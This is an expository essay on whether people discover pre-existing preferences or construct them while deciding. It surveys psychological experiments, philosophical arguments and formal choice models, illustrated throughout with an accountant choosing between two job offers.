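# Constructed and discovered preferences: do people find out what they want or form it by reasoning?

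## What is in dispute

Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about where preferences come from. On one view, a person who faces a choice already ranks one option above the other and reports that ranking when asked. On another view, which psychologists call preference construction, the person often has no ranking until asked and forms one while answering. The disagreement is sharpest over options that differ in many ways, such as jobs, medical treatments and public policies.

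An accountant has two job offers. A software firm offers $68,000 a year, a 45-minute commute, and a one-year contract that is likely to be renewed. She liked the people who interviewed her there. The county government offers $60,000, a 15-minute commute, and a permanent post, but she found her prospective colleagues polite and a little dull. A friend asks which job she prefers, and after thinking for a while she says the county. The dispute is about whether she already preferred the county job when her friend asked or formed that preference while she was thinking. She may not be able to tell, and she could give the same answer in either case.

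Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to imagine two job offers from department-store chains, one with a better salary and more vacation, the other with a shorter commute and a private office. The researchers used a job decision because the standard theory of rational choice fits this kind of decision most easily. If people already have a ranking of their options for any decision outside their daily habits, they should have one for a choice between jobs.

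### Preference and its formal conditions

A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that it belongs to someone and is an evaluation rather than a belief about facts. So the accountant's liking for short commutes is not yet a preference between the jobs, and neither is her belief that the county has the better pension. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are also total, meaning that they take everything into account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects that account and denies that economists need an explicit definition at all, but the distinction between total and partial preferences helps to identify what is in dispute. The accountant surely has partial preferences before her friend says anything, such as for more pay over less and for 15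 minutes in the car over 45. The doubt is about how much each of these counts, and so about her total preference between the jobs.

Economic theory usually assumes that a person's preferences are complete and transitive, as the psychologist Paul Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of the experimental work. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging the options equally good, so an accountant who has not yet judged how the two jobs compare has incomplete preferences. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a bank makes the accountant a third offer, and she prefers the county to the firm and the firm to the bank, she should prefer the county to the bank. But she might not if she decides the first comparison on security, the second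 on colleagues, and the third on the bank's much higher pay.

A utility function is a way of writing a ranking in numbers. It gives the county job a higher number than the firm's exactly when she prefers the county job, and in the simplest version only the order of the numbers matters, so that 2 and 1 do as well as 600 and 1. Such a function can exist only if her preferences are complete and transitive. For options with several features, theorists commonly go further and treat the utility of an option as a weighted sum. Each feature gets a score, each score gets a weight for importance, and the products add up. With invented scores out of 10 and two sets of weights, the accountant's case might look like this:

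| Feature | Firm | County | Weights, version 1 | Weights, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 8 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Commute | 3 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Colleagues | 9 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Security | 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The version 1 weights give the county a total of 6.6 and the firm 6.0, while the version 2 weights give the county 5.8 and the firm 7.1. The scores being weighted are the same in both versions, so only the weights change the result. Much of the dispute is about whether she had any particular weights before she had to use them.

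Two further conditions concern how she is asked. Description invariance means that equivalent descriptions of the options should yield the same ranking. Her ranking should be the same whether the firm tells her that it renews nine contracts in ten or that it lets one in ten lapse. Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same ranking. Her friend could ask her to choose a job, or ask what county salary would make the two jobs equally good. Suppose she chooses the county job, which pays $60,000. If she names $57,000 as the equalizing salary, that answer also ranks the county first. If she names $63,000, it ranks the firm first and contradicts her choice.

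Slovic compares measuring preferences with weighing objects. A pan balance and a sliding scale put two objects in the same order of weight, and if they didn't, nobody would much trust the idea of weight. But two methods of measuring preferences quite often produce different orders. This result, known as preference reversal, was the main reason Slovic and others began to ask in what sense preferences exist.

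The accountant's reply to her friend is a stated preference. If she then signs with the firm, an economist who sees only the signature will infer the opposite preference, which is called a revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind. On that definition, it makes little sense to ask what she preferred during the pause, since a preference is only a pattern in what she chooses or would choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow Samuelson that far. His definition would not settle the dispute, because one could still ask whether her choices follow the same pattern when the jobs are presented differently.

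### Three umpires and four positions

In 1990, the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the main options with an old story about three baseball umpires, who rule on whether each pitch is a ball or a strike. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic opens his review with the same story.

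Tversky and Thaler matched each umpire to a view of preferences. The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that preferences exist, as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last umpire represents the view that people commonly construct their preferences as they answer. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted this last view best.

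The views differ in how they treat conflicting answers. If people discover their preferences, an accountant who chooses the county job but prices the firm job higher has made a mistake in at least one answer, and it is worth finding out which. If she constructed both answers, there may have been no prior fact for either to get wrong. This view still allows for some prior facts. An umpire's call settles whether a pitch counts as a strike, but the pitch crosses the plate at a definite height whatever he says. Similarly, someone who thinks the accountant constructed her ranking can agree that she already cared about money and her evenings.

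The literature contains four positions, which do not exactly correspond to the three umpires. The oldest is that people store a ranking and read it off. According to Simon and colleagues, a central tenet of classical theories of choice is that people have a stable, well-defined and discernible order of preferences. Slovic likens this order to a "master list". On this view, the accountant pauses only to look up the entries or, at most, to do the sum in the table above with weights she already has.

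A second position is that the ranking already exists, but she has to find out what it is. She might think harder, spend a day in each office, or take one of the jobs and notice how she feels on Sunday evenings. The best-known version is the economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, that people have consistent preferences but discover them through practice and feedback. If so, her first answer may be poor evidence of what she prefers, and later ones should be better.

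Those who hold that preferences are constructed think people often have no overall ranking to find. Slovic, drawing on the psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, lists some ways people make one. The accountant might decide that security matters most and take whichever job has more of it. She might ignore small differences until only one large one remains. Or she might bring in a new consideration, such as the county's nearness to her sister, that makes a close choice easy. Each method is sensible, but they can lead to different jobs.

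The fourth position is a mixture. Fischhoff (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argues that people must build specific preferences out of more basic values because they cannot know what they want in every possible situation. On this view, the accountant already has the basic values and later uses them to rank the two jobs. Other mixed views hold that the answer varies by domain, so the accountant may have a settled preference for tea over coffee but none between the offers. Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2010), in *Values and preferences*, point out that part of the disagreement is verbal. If "constructed" means that a preference shifts with context, they think that all preferences are constructed, since context affects nearly every part of judgment. If it means that the person calculates the preference while deciding, construction comes in degrees that depend on the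 person's goals, mental limits and experience. This seems right, but it makes a mixed view easy to hold and hard to test. To be useful, a mixed view has to specify in advance where people will have rankings and where they will not.

Discovery and construction are the hardest to tell apart, because both may feel like working out what one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. A gap may be resolvable in exactly one way, in which case observation or reflection can uncover a complete ranking that was already there. It may be resolvable in several ways, so that the outcome is undetermined until the person fills the gap. Or it may not be resolvable at all, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In a thought experiment, the accountant decides twice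 from the same starting point and with the same facts, once by listing pros and cons and once by talking it through with her sister. If she has a latent ranking and reasons well, she should choose the same job both times. If she is constructing a ranking, she could choose the county one time and the firm the other, and be content with both choices without being mistaken in either.

### Which choices count as complex

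The argument that people construct their preferences concerns complex domains, and Slovic's examples include gambles, careers, homes, surgical treatments and environments. Almost nobody thinks that people construct a new preference each time they order coffee. Four features make a domain complex in this sense. First, the options differ on many attributes. Second, the person has no familiar rate for trading one attribute against another. The accountant, for example, has never had to put a dollar value on an hour of driving or on livelier colleagues. Third, the person has little experience of such choices; the accountant has changed jobs perhaps three times. Fourth, feedback is rare, since the accountant will learn what one of the jobs is like but never how she would have felt in the other.

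These features come in degrees, and a choice can have some without the others. A recruiter who has watched hundreds of people change jobs has a good deal of second-hand experience, and buying a house involves many considerations even for someone buying her sixth. On most of the theories, the accountant had to turn partial or conflicting evaluations into one consistent ranking, a process called coherentification. The term applies whether that ranking already existed or was formed in the process.

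### Change, knowledge and existence

Writers on both sides sometimes treat three separate questions as one: whether preferences change, whether people know them, and whether they exist before anyone asks about them. Evidence on one question is often weak evidence on the others.

A preference could exist before anyone asks about it and still change over time or be unknown to the person who has it. Body temperature is like this. It rises and falls over the day, and most people could not state theirs at a given moment, but it exists whether or not anyone measures it. If the accountant would have taken the firm's offer at 25 but takes the county's at 40, her preference has changed, perhaps because she now has children. That change does not show whether she constructed her preference on either occasion. Her ranking may also change because a belief did. If she hears that the firm is losing money,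 she may switch to the county without caring any more or less about security than before.

Whether she knows what she prefers is also a separate question. She may tell her friend that she prefers the county, accept the post, and feel her heart sink as she signs. A natural reading is that she preferred the firm all along without knowing it, although signing may have prompted a new evaluation. She can also be fully aware of a preference that she formed a minute ago.

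Stable answers are the hardest evidence to interpret. If the accountant gives the same answer a year later, she may have had a stored ranking all along, but she could also have constructed it on the day her friend asked and remembered it since, or come to like the job she took. Agreement between the first answer and later ones is therefore not enough to show that a preference existed before the first question. Inconsistent answers are also weak evidence that preferences are constructed, since a person who has a real preference but knows it poorly will also answer inconsistently.

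### Why it matters for the use of answers

Economists put a money value on clean air by asking people what they would pay for it, and doctors ask patients which treatment they want. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), call it an article of faith in such work that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions are neutral tools for eliciting them. When people do not know what they want, the questions can introduce random error by confusing them, systematic error by hinting at a correct answer, or unduly extreme judgments by suggesting that opinion is clearer than it is. Only the random error shrinks as the sample grows. If a survey's wording pushes everyone towards the county job, asking ten thousand accountants instead of a hundred makes the result more precise but no less biased.

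Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, conclude that measuring preferences is often more like building something than uncovering it, and that it needs standards equivalent to a building code. Developers of AI systems now face the same question when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people have rated or chosen as better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in RLHF: that each rater has a preference about the response, that the task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They think these assumptions plausibly hold where one response is clearly better than another. They are less confident about contested questions of value, where they place answers on a spectrum from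 settled preferences, through constructed ones, to non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion on the question. All of these look the same in a dataset because each is recorded as a click on one response or the other.

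## Philosophical arguments over whether a preference exists before it is formed

Two philosophers could agree about every thought the accountant had and still disagree about whether she preferred the county job before her friend asked, because they could disagree about what it takes to have a preference. If it takes only being disposed to choose the county job when the choice arose, she may have had a preference all along. If it also requires her to have made up her mind, she had none until she finished thinking.

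### Preferences as dispositions

A vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, and Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, argues that preferences in economics are dispositions too. He is addressing a different debate, about whether preferences are patterns of behaviour or states of mind, but his account is also a good argument for latent preferences.

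On Guala's definition, a thing has a disposition to do B in circumstances C if its causal properties make it do B when C occurs. The definition does not specify a mechanism, so the mechanism can vary from one occasion to the next. Guala imagines a man, Tony, who once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time he followed a gut feeling, the second time he remembered the food poisoning and reasoned his way to a refusal, and the third time he refused out of habit. Guala thinks Tony has the same preference throughout. If he is right about the second refusal, the fact that the accountant reasoned her way to an answer does not show that she had no preference beforehand.

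Preferences are more complex than fragility because their effect on behavior depends on beliefs. Tony may prefer one pizzeria but go to another because he thinks the first is closed, while Vincent goes to the second because he likes it best. Guala therefore calls preferences belief-dependent dispositions. They need not involve reflection, and he attributes them to hermit crabs because crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

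Conflicting dispositions are a problem for the idea of latent preferences. Suppose it was true of the accountant all along that she would pick the county if her friend asked her to choose, but would rank the firm first if her friend asked for an equalizing salary. Both dispositions are as real as the fragility of the vase. One could conclude that she has two preferences, one for each way of asking, but that means giving up procedure invariance and much of what economists want the concept of preference for. One could also say that she has a single preference and that one of the questions interferes with it, as bubble wrap keeps a fragile vase from breaking. This may sometimes be true, but it takes an independent reason to think that one question rather than the other is interfering. Without one, it seems more accurate to say that she has a complicated disposition to answer questions and no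 preference between the jobs.

One of Guala's own examples shows how a perfectly stable disposition can fail to contain a ranking. A buyer compares three cars:

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, a buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that wins on more features. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. The buyer has no favourite to discover, because which car she ends up with depends on the order in which she compares them. If she starts with X and Y and then compares the winner with Z, she buys Z. If she starts with Y and Z and then compares the winner with X, she buys X. An observer who knew her rule could still predict each choice between two cars, and Guala is willing to call the pattern an intransitive preference.

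It also matters how much happens between the trigger and the response. Someone with a gift for languages might be able to learn Portuguese in a year, but she does not speak it now. Similarly, "she would prefer the county if she thought about it" may describe only a readiness to form a preference. If the accountant only has to remember how much she hates driving, it is natural to say that she already preferred the county. This is much less natural if she first has to decide how much an hour in the car matters against $8,000 a year. The dispositional account does not distinguish these cases, and there may be no sharp line between them.

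### Making up one's mind

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people seldom look inward to find out what they believe. Someone who wants to know whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the state of the world, just as she would to answer whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world.

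Richard Moran extended the idea to other attitudes, but he distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that "I don't know what I want" can express. A man who feels uneasy whenever a certain friend talks to other people may wonder whether he is jealous, and he can settle that by discovering something about himself. The accountant, however, may be wondering what to want. In that case, Moran thinks, she is not ignorant of a fact about herself, because her desire is itself unsettled, and she ends the uncertainty by deciding. That is why she thinks about pay, driving and colleagues instead of searching for a feeling. It is also why it would be odd for her to conclude that, judging by her past behaviour, she appears to prefer the county. Her friend expects her to give reasons for taking the job and to answer for them.

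Charles Taylor makes a related claim, that an emotion or desire depends partly on how the person understands it. Someone who comes to see her guilt as misplaced, for example, no longer feels the same guilt. The accountant might first describe the pull of the county job as wanting an easy life, and then decide that she really wants her evenings at home. If she believes the new description, she may stop being ashamed of the desire. Articulating the desire this way may also change what would satisfy it. Working from home one day a week might now do as well as a short commute, although that was no part of wanting an easy life.

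Taylor calls judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy "strong evaluation". *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the idea to his 1976 paper "Responsibility for Self". He contrasts the strong evaluator with a "simple weigher", whose preferences, according to *Strong evaluations*, lack reflexivity, articulacy and depth. If he is right, the case that people form preferences by reasoning should be strongest for choices that involve what sort of person someone wants to be, and weak for choices such as which ice cream to eat.

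His claim has limits, some of which Moran identified. A new description has no effect unless the person believes it, and she can't believe it at will. Believing it also doesn't always make it true. Someone who believes she is ambivalent about a job is ambivalent to that extent, but someone who believes she is wholehearted about it may be deceiving herself. If she can be wrong about this, there is a fact about her attitude that her belief doesn't determine.

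The philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, accepts that people look outward to learn their desires, but not that they must be forming those desires when they do so. In his example, a companion asks whether he would like the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street. He thinks about the food, the décor and the trip, concludes that the Indian restaurant is best, and says he wants to go there. Byrne agrees that he has formed a new desire. But he might do the same thing if he had wanted Indian food for days. Even then, he would often think about how good the restaurant is and work out from that what he wants. The most important point in the debate about transparency seems to be that people can look outward to answer such a question whether they are reporting an old desire or forming a new one. The accountant's train of thought about pay and commuting is therefore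 poor evidence for either side.

Byrne sums up the method in a rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. He rejects a version that replaces "desirable" with "best". A diner can want sushi even though the Indian restaurant is better. A diner can also go to dinner with a bore without wanting to, because the bore might otherwise refuse to publish the diner's poetry and the other options are worse. The rule with "desirable" gives people knowledge of their desires because they mostly want what they judge desirable.

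Desires do not always follow verdicts, though. In another of Byrne's cases, he lies on the sofa, miserable. The sun is shining, and he knows that a bicycle ride by the river would cheer him up, but he does not want to go. Moran can reply that transparency is a standard for rational people rather than a law of psychology, and that something has gone wrong with the man on the sofa. Still, if desires can fail to follow verdicts, making up one's mind cannot fully explain where desires come from.

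Other philosophers give detection a larger role. David Armstrong thought people have an inner sense, something like a scanner for their own mental states. A simpler view is that people infer their desires from small promptings they notice, such as a sinking feeling on picturing the first Monday at the county office. On either view, the accountant's thinking could reveal a desire she already had.

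One objection to Moran is that deliberation depends on detecting what one already wants. On this view, the accountant counts a short commute as an advantage only because she already knows that she wants more time at home. Byrne thinks this gets the psychology wrong. When he considers joining a discussion in the department lounge, he asks whether people will applaud his remarks or whether he will embarrass himself, not whether he wants to join in. He seems right that people don't need to know what they want in order to deliberate, but earlier attitudes can affect a judgment without the person's knowing about them. Two people with the same facts about a 45-minute drive can disagree about how bad it is, most likely because they already cared about different things. Whether those earlier concerns are enough to fix a preference between the two jobs remains open. An account of desire can't settle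 that, because the accountant might want both jobs without preferring either.

### Gaps in the ranking

Suppose, then, that the accountant preferred neither job when her friend asked. An economist might call her indifferent, but Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used the small-improvement argument to contend that this description is often wrong.

1. She does not prefer the firm's offer to the county's, or the county's to the firm's.
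2. The firm raises its offer from $68,000 to $68,500, and she prefers the new offer to the old one.
3. She does not prefer the new offer to the county's.
4. If she had been indifferent between the firm's old offer and the county's, she would prefer the new offer to both.
5. So she was not indifferent between them.

In symbols, F is the firm's old offer, F⁺ is its new one and C is the county's. If F⁺ ≻ F and F ∼ C, then F⁺ ≻ C. She does not prefer F⁺ to C, so F ∼ C must be false. Since she also does not prefer F to C or C to F, her preferences are incomplete.

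The fourth step is open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, but she may much prefer the first cup to the thousandth. The accountant may similarly have a preference between the jobs that is too small for her to notice.

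Insensitivity to small differences can explain her indecision after a raise only if the raise is small enough. Suppose she notices a difference in overall merit only when it is worth more than $300. If she cannot separate the original offers, the firm's is at most $300 worse than the county's. A $500 raise might then leave it only $200 better, which she would not notice, but a raise of more than $600 would put it more than $300 ahead. If she is still torn when the firm offers $71,000, this insensitivity is not the reason, at least if it is the same for every comparison.

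Raz concludes that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks that many such options are still comparable. She calls them "on a par", and regards parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her best-known argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is plainly more creative than some dreadful painter. She imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the one before, that ends with Michelangelo. Chang argues that a slight improvement could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. But neither seems more creative, and by the small-improvement argument, they do not seem equal either. Critics reply that her principle about the series of painters resembles the one in the old puzzle about baldness, where losing one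 hair never makes a man bald and yet some men are bald.

Raz and Chang are concerned mainly with which option is better, rather than with which one somebody prefers. But if a person tries to prefer what she has most reason to prefer, and her reasons do not rank the options, she has no ranking to find. Raz holds that reasons often make several options eligible and leave the choice to the will. Chang goes further and thinks that a person can give herself a new reason by committing herself to one of two options on a par. If the accountant commits herself to a life in public service, she can turn down another $3,000 from the firm without being irrational, though she could equally well have committed herself to the firm. On this account her preference is new but not arbitrary.

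Creating a reason just by wanting to have one may seem too easy. Deciding to eat a stale sandwich, for example, does not make it a better lunch. Chang answers that commitment can create reasons only when a person's other reasons do not settle the choice, so her view depends on whether such cases really exist.

One alternative is that one of the jobs suits the accountant better and she has not worked out which. This explains the small-improvement pattern quite well, because she can be certain that $68,500 beats $68,000 and still be very unsure how to compare pay with security. It is plausible as long as she is missing facts about the jobs, such as how often the firm renews contracts. But if she has those facts and is still torn, her ignorance must be about how much she cares about pay and security, and the dispute is over whether there is already a fact about that.

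John Broome offered another reading in 1997. Suppose the firm's salary rises a dollar at a time from $30,000 to $150,000. The county job is better at the lowest salary, and the firm's job is better at the highest. Over some range in between, neither seems better. On Raz's view, it is false within that range that the firm's job is better and also false that the county job is better. Broome thinks it is indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

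Broome starts from the ends of the stretch, where it is hard to believe that a single dollar makes the firm's job better. So there should be salaries at which it is neither true nor false that the firm's job is better. If Raz is right, it is still false at those salaries that the county's job is better. But Broome holds that if one of these claims is false and the other is not, the other must be true. The firm's job would then be better at all of those salaries, so there would be no borderline cases and the boundary would be sharp. He concludes that comparisons with vague boundaries have no zone of incommensurability inside them. Some critics reject the principle this argument relies on.

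This matters less than one might expect to whether preferences exist in advance. If the accountant's preference is vague, she can make it precise in favour of either job, much as a legislature can set the age of adulthood at 18 or 21, and neither result uncovers an earlier truth. She has something to discover only if she is ignorant of her preference, or if, as Timothy Williamson holds, vagueness is itself a kind of ignorance about where sharp boundaries lie.

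### What she would want on reflection

Someone who believes in latent preferences can concede that nothing in the accountant's present state of mind ranks the jobs, and still argue that there is a fact about which one she would prefer if she knew everything relevant and thought it through. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Harsanyi all gave such informed desires a central place, mostly to say what is good for a person. The proposal is convincing when her only problem is a factual mistake. If she leans towards the firm because nobody has told her that it is losing money, it makes sense to say that she really prefers the county.

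Reflection usually has to settle conflicts among the things a person values as well as correct mistakes, and new facts may not help settle those conflicts. In Joe Carlsmith's example, most people would say that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. They may also feel that there is no morally significant difference between the cases. These three claims are inconsistent. People who find all of them plausible can restore consistency by rejecting any one, so this pure case of coherentification can end in at least three places.

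People who do not believe in an independent moral truth might say that the right answer is whatever they would conclude at the end of reflection. Carlsmith objects that their reflection could veer off in any direction, even towards making as many bricks as possible, and the conclusion would count as correct because they had reached it. He thinks ethical reflection is more like deciding what to do than drawing a map. The same could be said of the accountant's reflection if she has no latent ranking for it to track.

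Her conclusion may also depend on the order in which she learns things. If she spends a week with the firm's lively team and then reads about people who lost their jobs at 50, she may come to a different view than if she had done the reading first, even though she would end up with the same information. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the form of the information matters too. The same facts may move a person differently when presented in a table, a photograph or a story. There is no neutral form in which she could take in all the facts and see what she wants.

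In 1994, David Sobel raised a problem for comparing lives. A proper comparison seems to require knowing what each life is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to live a traditional Amish life may be never having known the alternatives, and someone who has sampled many other lives can't experience that. One possible reply is to wipe the person's memory after each sample and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that the restored memories would produce a single, trustworthy verdict. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that someone able to take in so many perspectives would be very different from the person who has to choose, so it is unclear why the person choosing should care what this better-informed person thinks.

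Some of these objections are weaker if the idealisation is more modest. The accountant does not need to know what it is like to be Amish to choose between two jobs. Peter Railton's version helps with Rosati's worry because it is based on what the informed person would want her uninformed self to want, rather than what she would want for herself. Whether the order in which the accountant thinks things over would change her choice is partly an empirical question. If nearly every sensible way of thinking it over would lead her to choose the county, it is reasonable to say that she has a latent preference for it.

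If the routes diverge, a defender can say that the accountant has a latent preference only where all reasonable routes agree. The resulting ranking is transitive as long as each route ends in a transitive ranking, but it has gaps where the routes disagree. This is probably the most defensible version of the proposal, but it concedes a good deal to the other side, because she has no preference to discover in those gaps. It also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Her present standards for good reflection may conflict with one another, and her future standards are no safer a guide, since even brainwashing could leave her convinced that it had been a good way to make up her mind.

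### Experiences and values that are new

In some choices a person cannot do the reflecting in advance. L. A. Paul's main example, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child. Paul argues that people can learn what being a parent is like for them only by having a child, and that the experience may also change what they care about most. A woman deciding whether to have a child therefore cannot work out by imagining the experience how much she would value it. If she goes ahead, she will assess the result with preferences that the experience helped to form.

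A mother's satisfaction after the birth does not show that she wanted a child all along. Having the child may have formed her preference, just as firing hardens a soft clay bowl. A mother who would not trade places with her childless friends may have had no preference for motherhood before the birth, or a preference against it.

Critics have replied that the woman can ask other parents, or consult research on how people's lives go after they have children. Paul grants that such evidence exists but thinks relying on it alone would mean setting aside the woman's own perspective on a very personal decision. Richard Pettigrew argues that the woman can treat her future values as uncertain, assign probabilities to the ways she might come to feel, and choose on that basis. He may well be right that she can choose rationally, but it does not follow that she already has a preference about what parenthood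 is like, and Paul need not deny that she has other relevant preferences. Paul suggests that the woman ask herself whether she wants to find out what her new life and new preferences would be like.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often come to value something through months or years of effort, so a single decision cannot show how they came to value it. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student does not yet value it as she hopes to, or she would not need the class, but she is not there only for the credits. She has an inkling that the music is worth more than she can currently hear in it, and she works towards a fuller appreciation that would justify the work. Callard calls such reasons proleptic because they anticipate a value that the person has not yet fully grasped.

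Someone who believes in latent preferences could answer that the inkling is itself a prior attitude. Perhaps the student has wanted for years to love music, which would explain why she enrolled. But a wish to love music is not yet a preference for any particular piece. If by December she would rather spend an evening listening to a Bach cantata than watching television, that preference probably began during the term.

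## Formal models of latent, incomplete and assembled preferences

Suppose the accountant's friend asks her about the two jobs on ten evenings, and she names the county on six and the firm on four. She may have a fixed preference that she reports with some error. She may have no preference between the jobs and give either answer. Or she may assemble a preference each evening from the reasons that come to mind. Each explanation has formal models, and they make different predictions about when she will contradict herself.

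### A fixed value plus noise

Random utility models express the latent view. Each option has a fixed value V for the person, but at any moment she acts on V plus a random error, and she picks whichever option then has the higher total. Under a common assumption about the errors (that they are independent and follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution), the probability that she picks A over B is given by the logistic formula:

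P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B))))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the values. The version 1 weights in the earlier table gave the county 6.6 and the firm 6.0. If those are the accountant's values, on a scale where the errors have their standard size, she names the county with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 0.65. On any two evenings she has a 46% chance of giving different answers. If the gap were 3 instead of 0.6, she would name the county 95% of the time and contradict herself on only 9% of pairs of evenings. The model therefore predicts that contradictions will be common when options are similar in value and rare when they are far apart.

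Over many evenings the errors should average out. If she names the county 646 times in 1,000, the log odds, ln(646/354), recover the gap of 0.6. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) treats the problem more generally. An experimenter, Alice, tries to learn Bob's preference from a growing series of choices between two options. She can succeed only if she first limits the set of preferences Bob might have.

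A person with fixed values can still give cyclic answers by accident. If three jobs had exactly the same value to the accountant and she compared each pair independently, her answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. When the values differ, the better option in each pair should win more than half the time, and these more frequent winners cannot form a cycle. A cycle that persists over hundreds of repetitions is therefore evidence against the model. In models of preference discovery, the errors also shrink with experience.

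As with surveys, averaging does not remove a consistent bias. If the friend's way of asking always adds 1 to the firm's value, the accountant will name the county on only about 40% of evenings. A modeller could let V depend on the question, but then V would no longer be a preference that exists independently of the question.

### Several utility functions that have to agree

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann worked out what happens to the standard theory of utility without the assumption of completeness. He replaced the single utility function with a set of them, U. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, write the condition, a person weakly prefers A to B (likes it at least as much) when every function in the set agrees:

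A ≽ B if and only if E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U

E is the expected value, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. When two functions conflict, the person reserves judgment, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) puts it.

Suppose the accountant's set contains both versions of the weights in the earlier table. The two versions rank the jobs in opposite orders, so she prefers neither. If the firm offers enough to raise its pay score from 8 to 9, its totals rise to 6.4 and 7.7. The new offer scores higher than the old one on both versions but still scores below the county's 6.6 on version 1. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and the model produces it without assuming that she overlooks small differences. The model does not settle whether the two jobs are incomparable or, as Chang would say, on a par.

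The preferences she does have cannot form a cycle, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C. But where the functions disagree, the model places no limits on her answers. She might toss a coin, or name whichever job her friend mentioned first. The six evenings on which she picked the county would then be no evidence that she values it more, and there would be no reason to expect the proportion to stabilize over more evenings.

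Gaps in preferences are hard to observe because people who have to choose will pick an option even when they cannot rank the options. Nielsen and Rigotti asked more than 1,300 people to compare pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank the two gambles, call them equally good, or say that they did not know. The researchers used the rankings to estimate each person's preferences, and paid people according to what those estimates implied they would choose in a question they never saw. Someone who was unsure therefore had a reason to say so rather than guess.

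In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they did not know, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of this. Among people who were sure of their estimate of its chances, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure, and the same share of people reported gaps in a version with known probabilities. Making the gambles more complex and ambiguous raised the share to 76%.

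The same people also faced the comparisons without the option to decline. Cycles and other violations of transitivity became far more common, and about a third of these violations were accounted for by the gaps and ties people had reported when free to do so. Nielsen and Rigotti also found that 95% of people stated a definite preference in one version and the opposite preference in the other. They interpret these reversals as gaps that people did not report and may not have been aware of. That figure probably overstates the number of gaps, since random utility also predicts reversals. The direct reports of gaps are better evidence, because people gave them most slowly and mostly about gambles with quite different payoffs, and used the "equally good" answer differently. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, came to a similar view by another method. When choices in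 their experiment departed from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, even flexible models with complete preferences often could not explain them.

### Reasons recalled in order

In 2007 the psychologists Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. According to the theory, people set a price by asking themselves a series of questions, such as why they would want to have the object and why they wouldn't. They take the questions one at a time, and the reasons they recall first make later ones harder to recall. Sellers start with the reasons for having the object and buyers with the reasons against, so they name different prices even if they have the same reasons in memory.

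A simplified version shows how order can decide a choice. Suppose the accountant has four equally weighty reasons in memory for each job, and she recalls all the reasons for the job she considers first but only half for the other. If she starts with the county, she recalls four reasons for it and two for the firm, so she chooses the county. Starting with the firm reverses the count, so she chooses the firm. If she had six reasons for the county and two for the firm, she would choose the county either way, by six to one or three to two. Query theory thus allows for stable choices when the reasons strongly favour one job, but when they are balanced, it predicts that she will choose whichever job she considers first.

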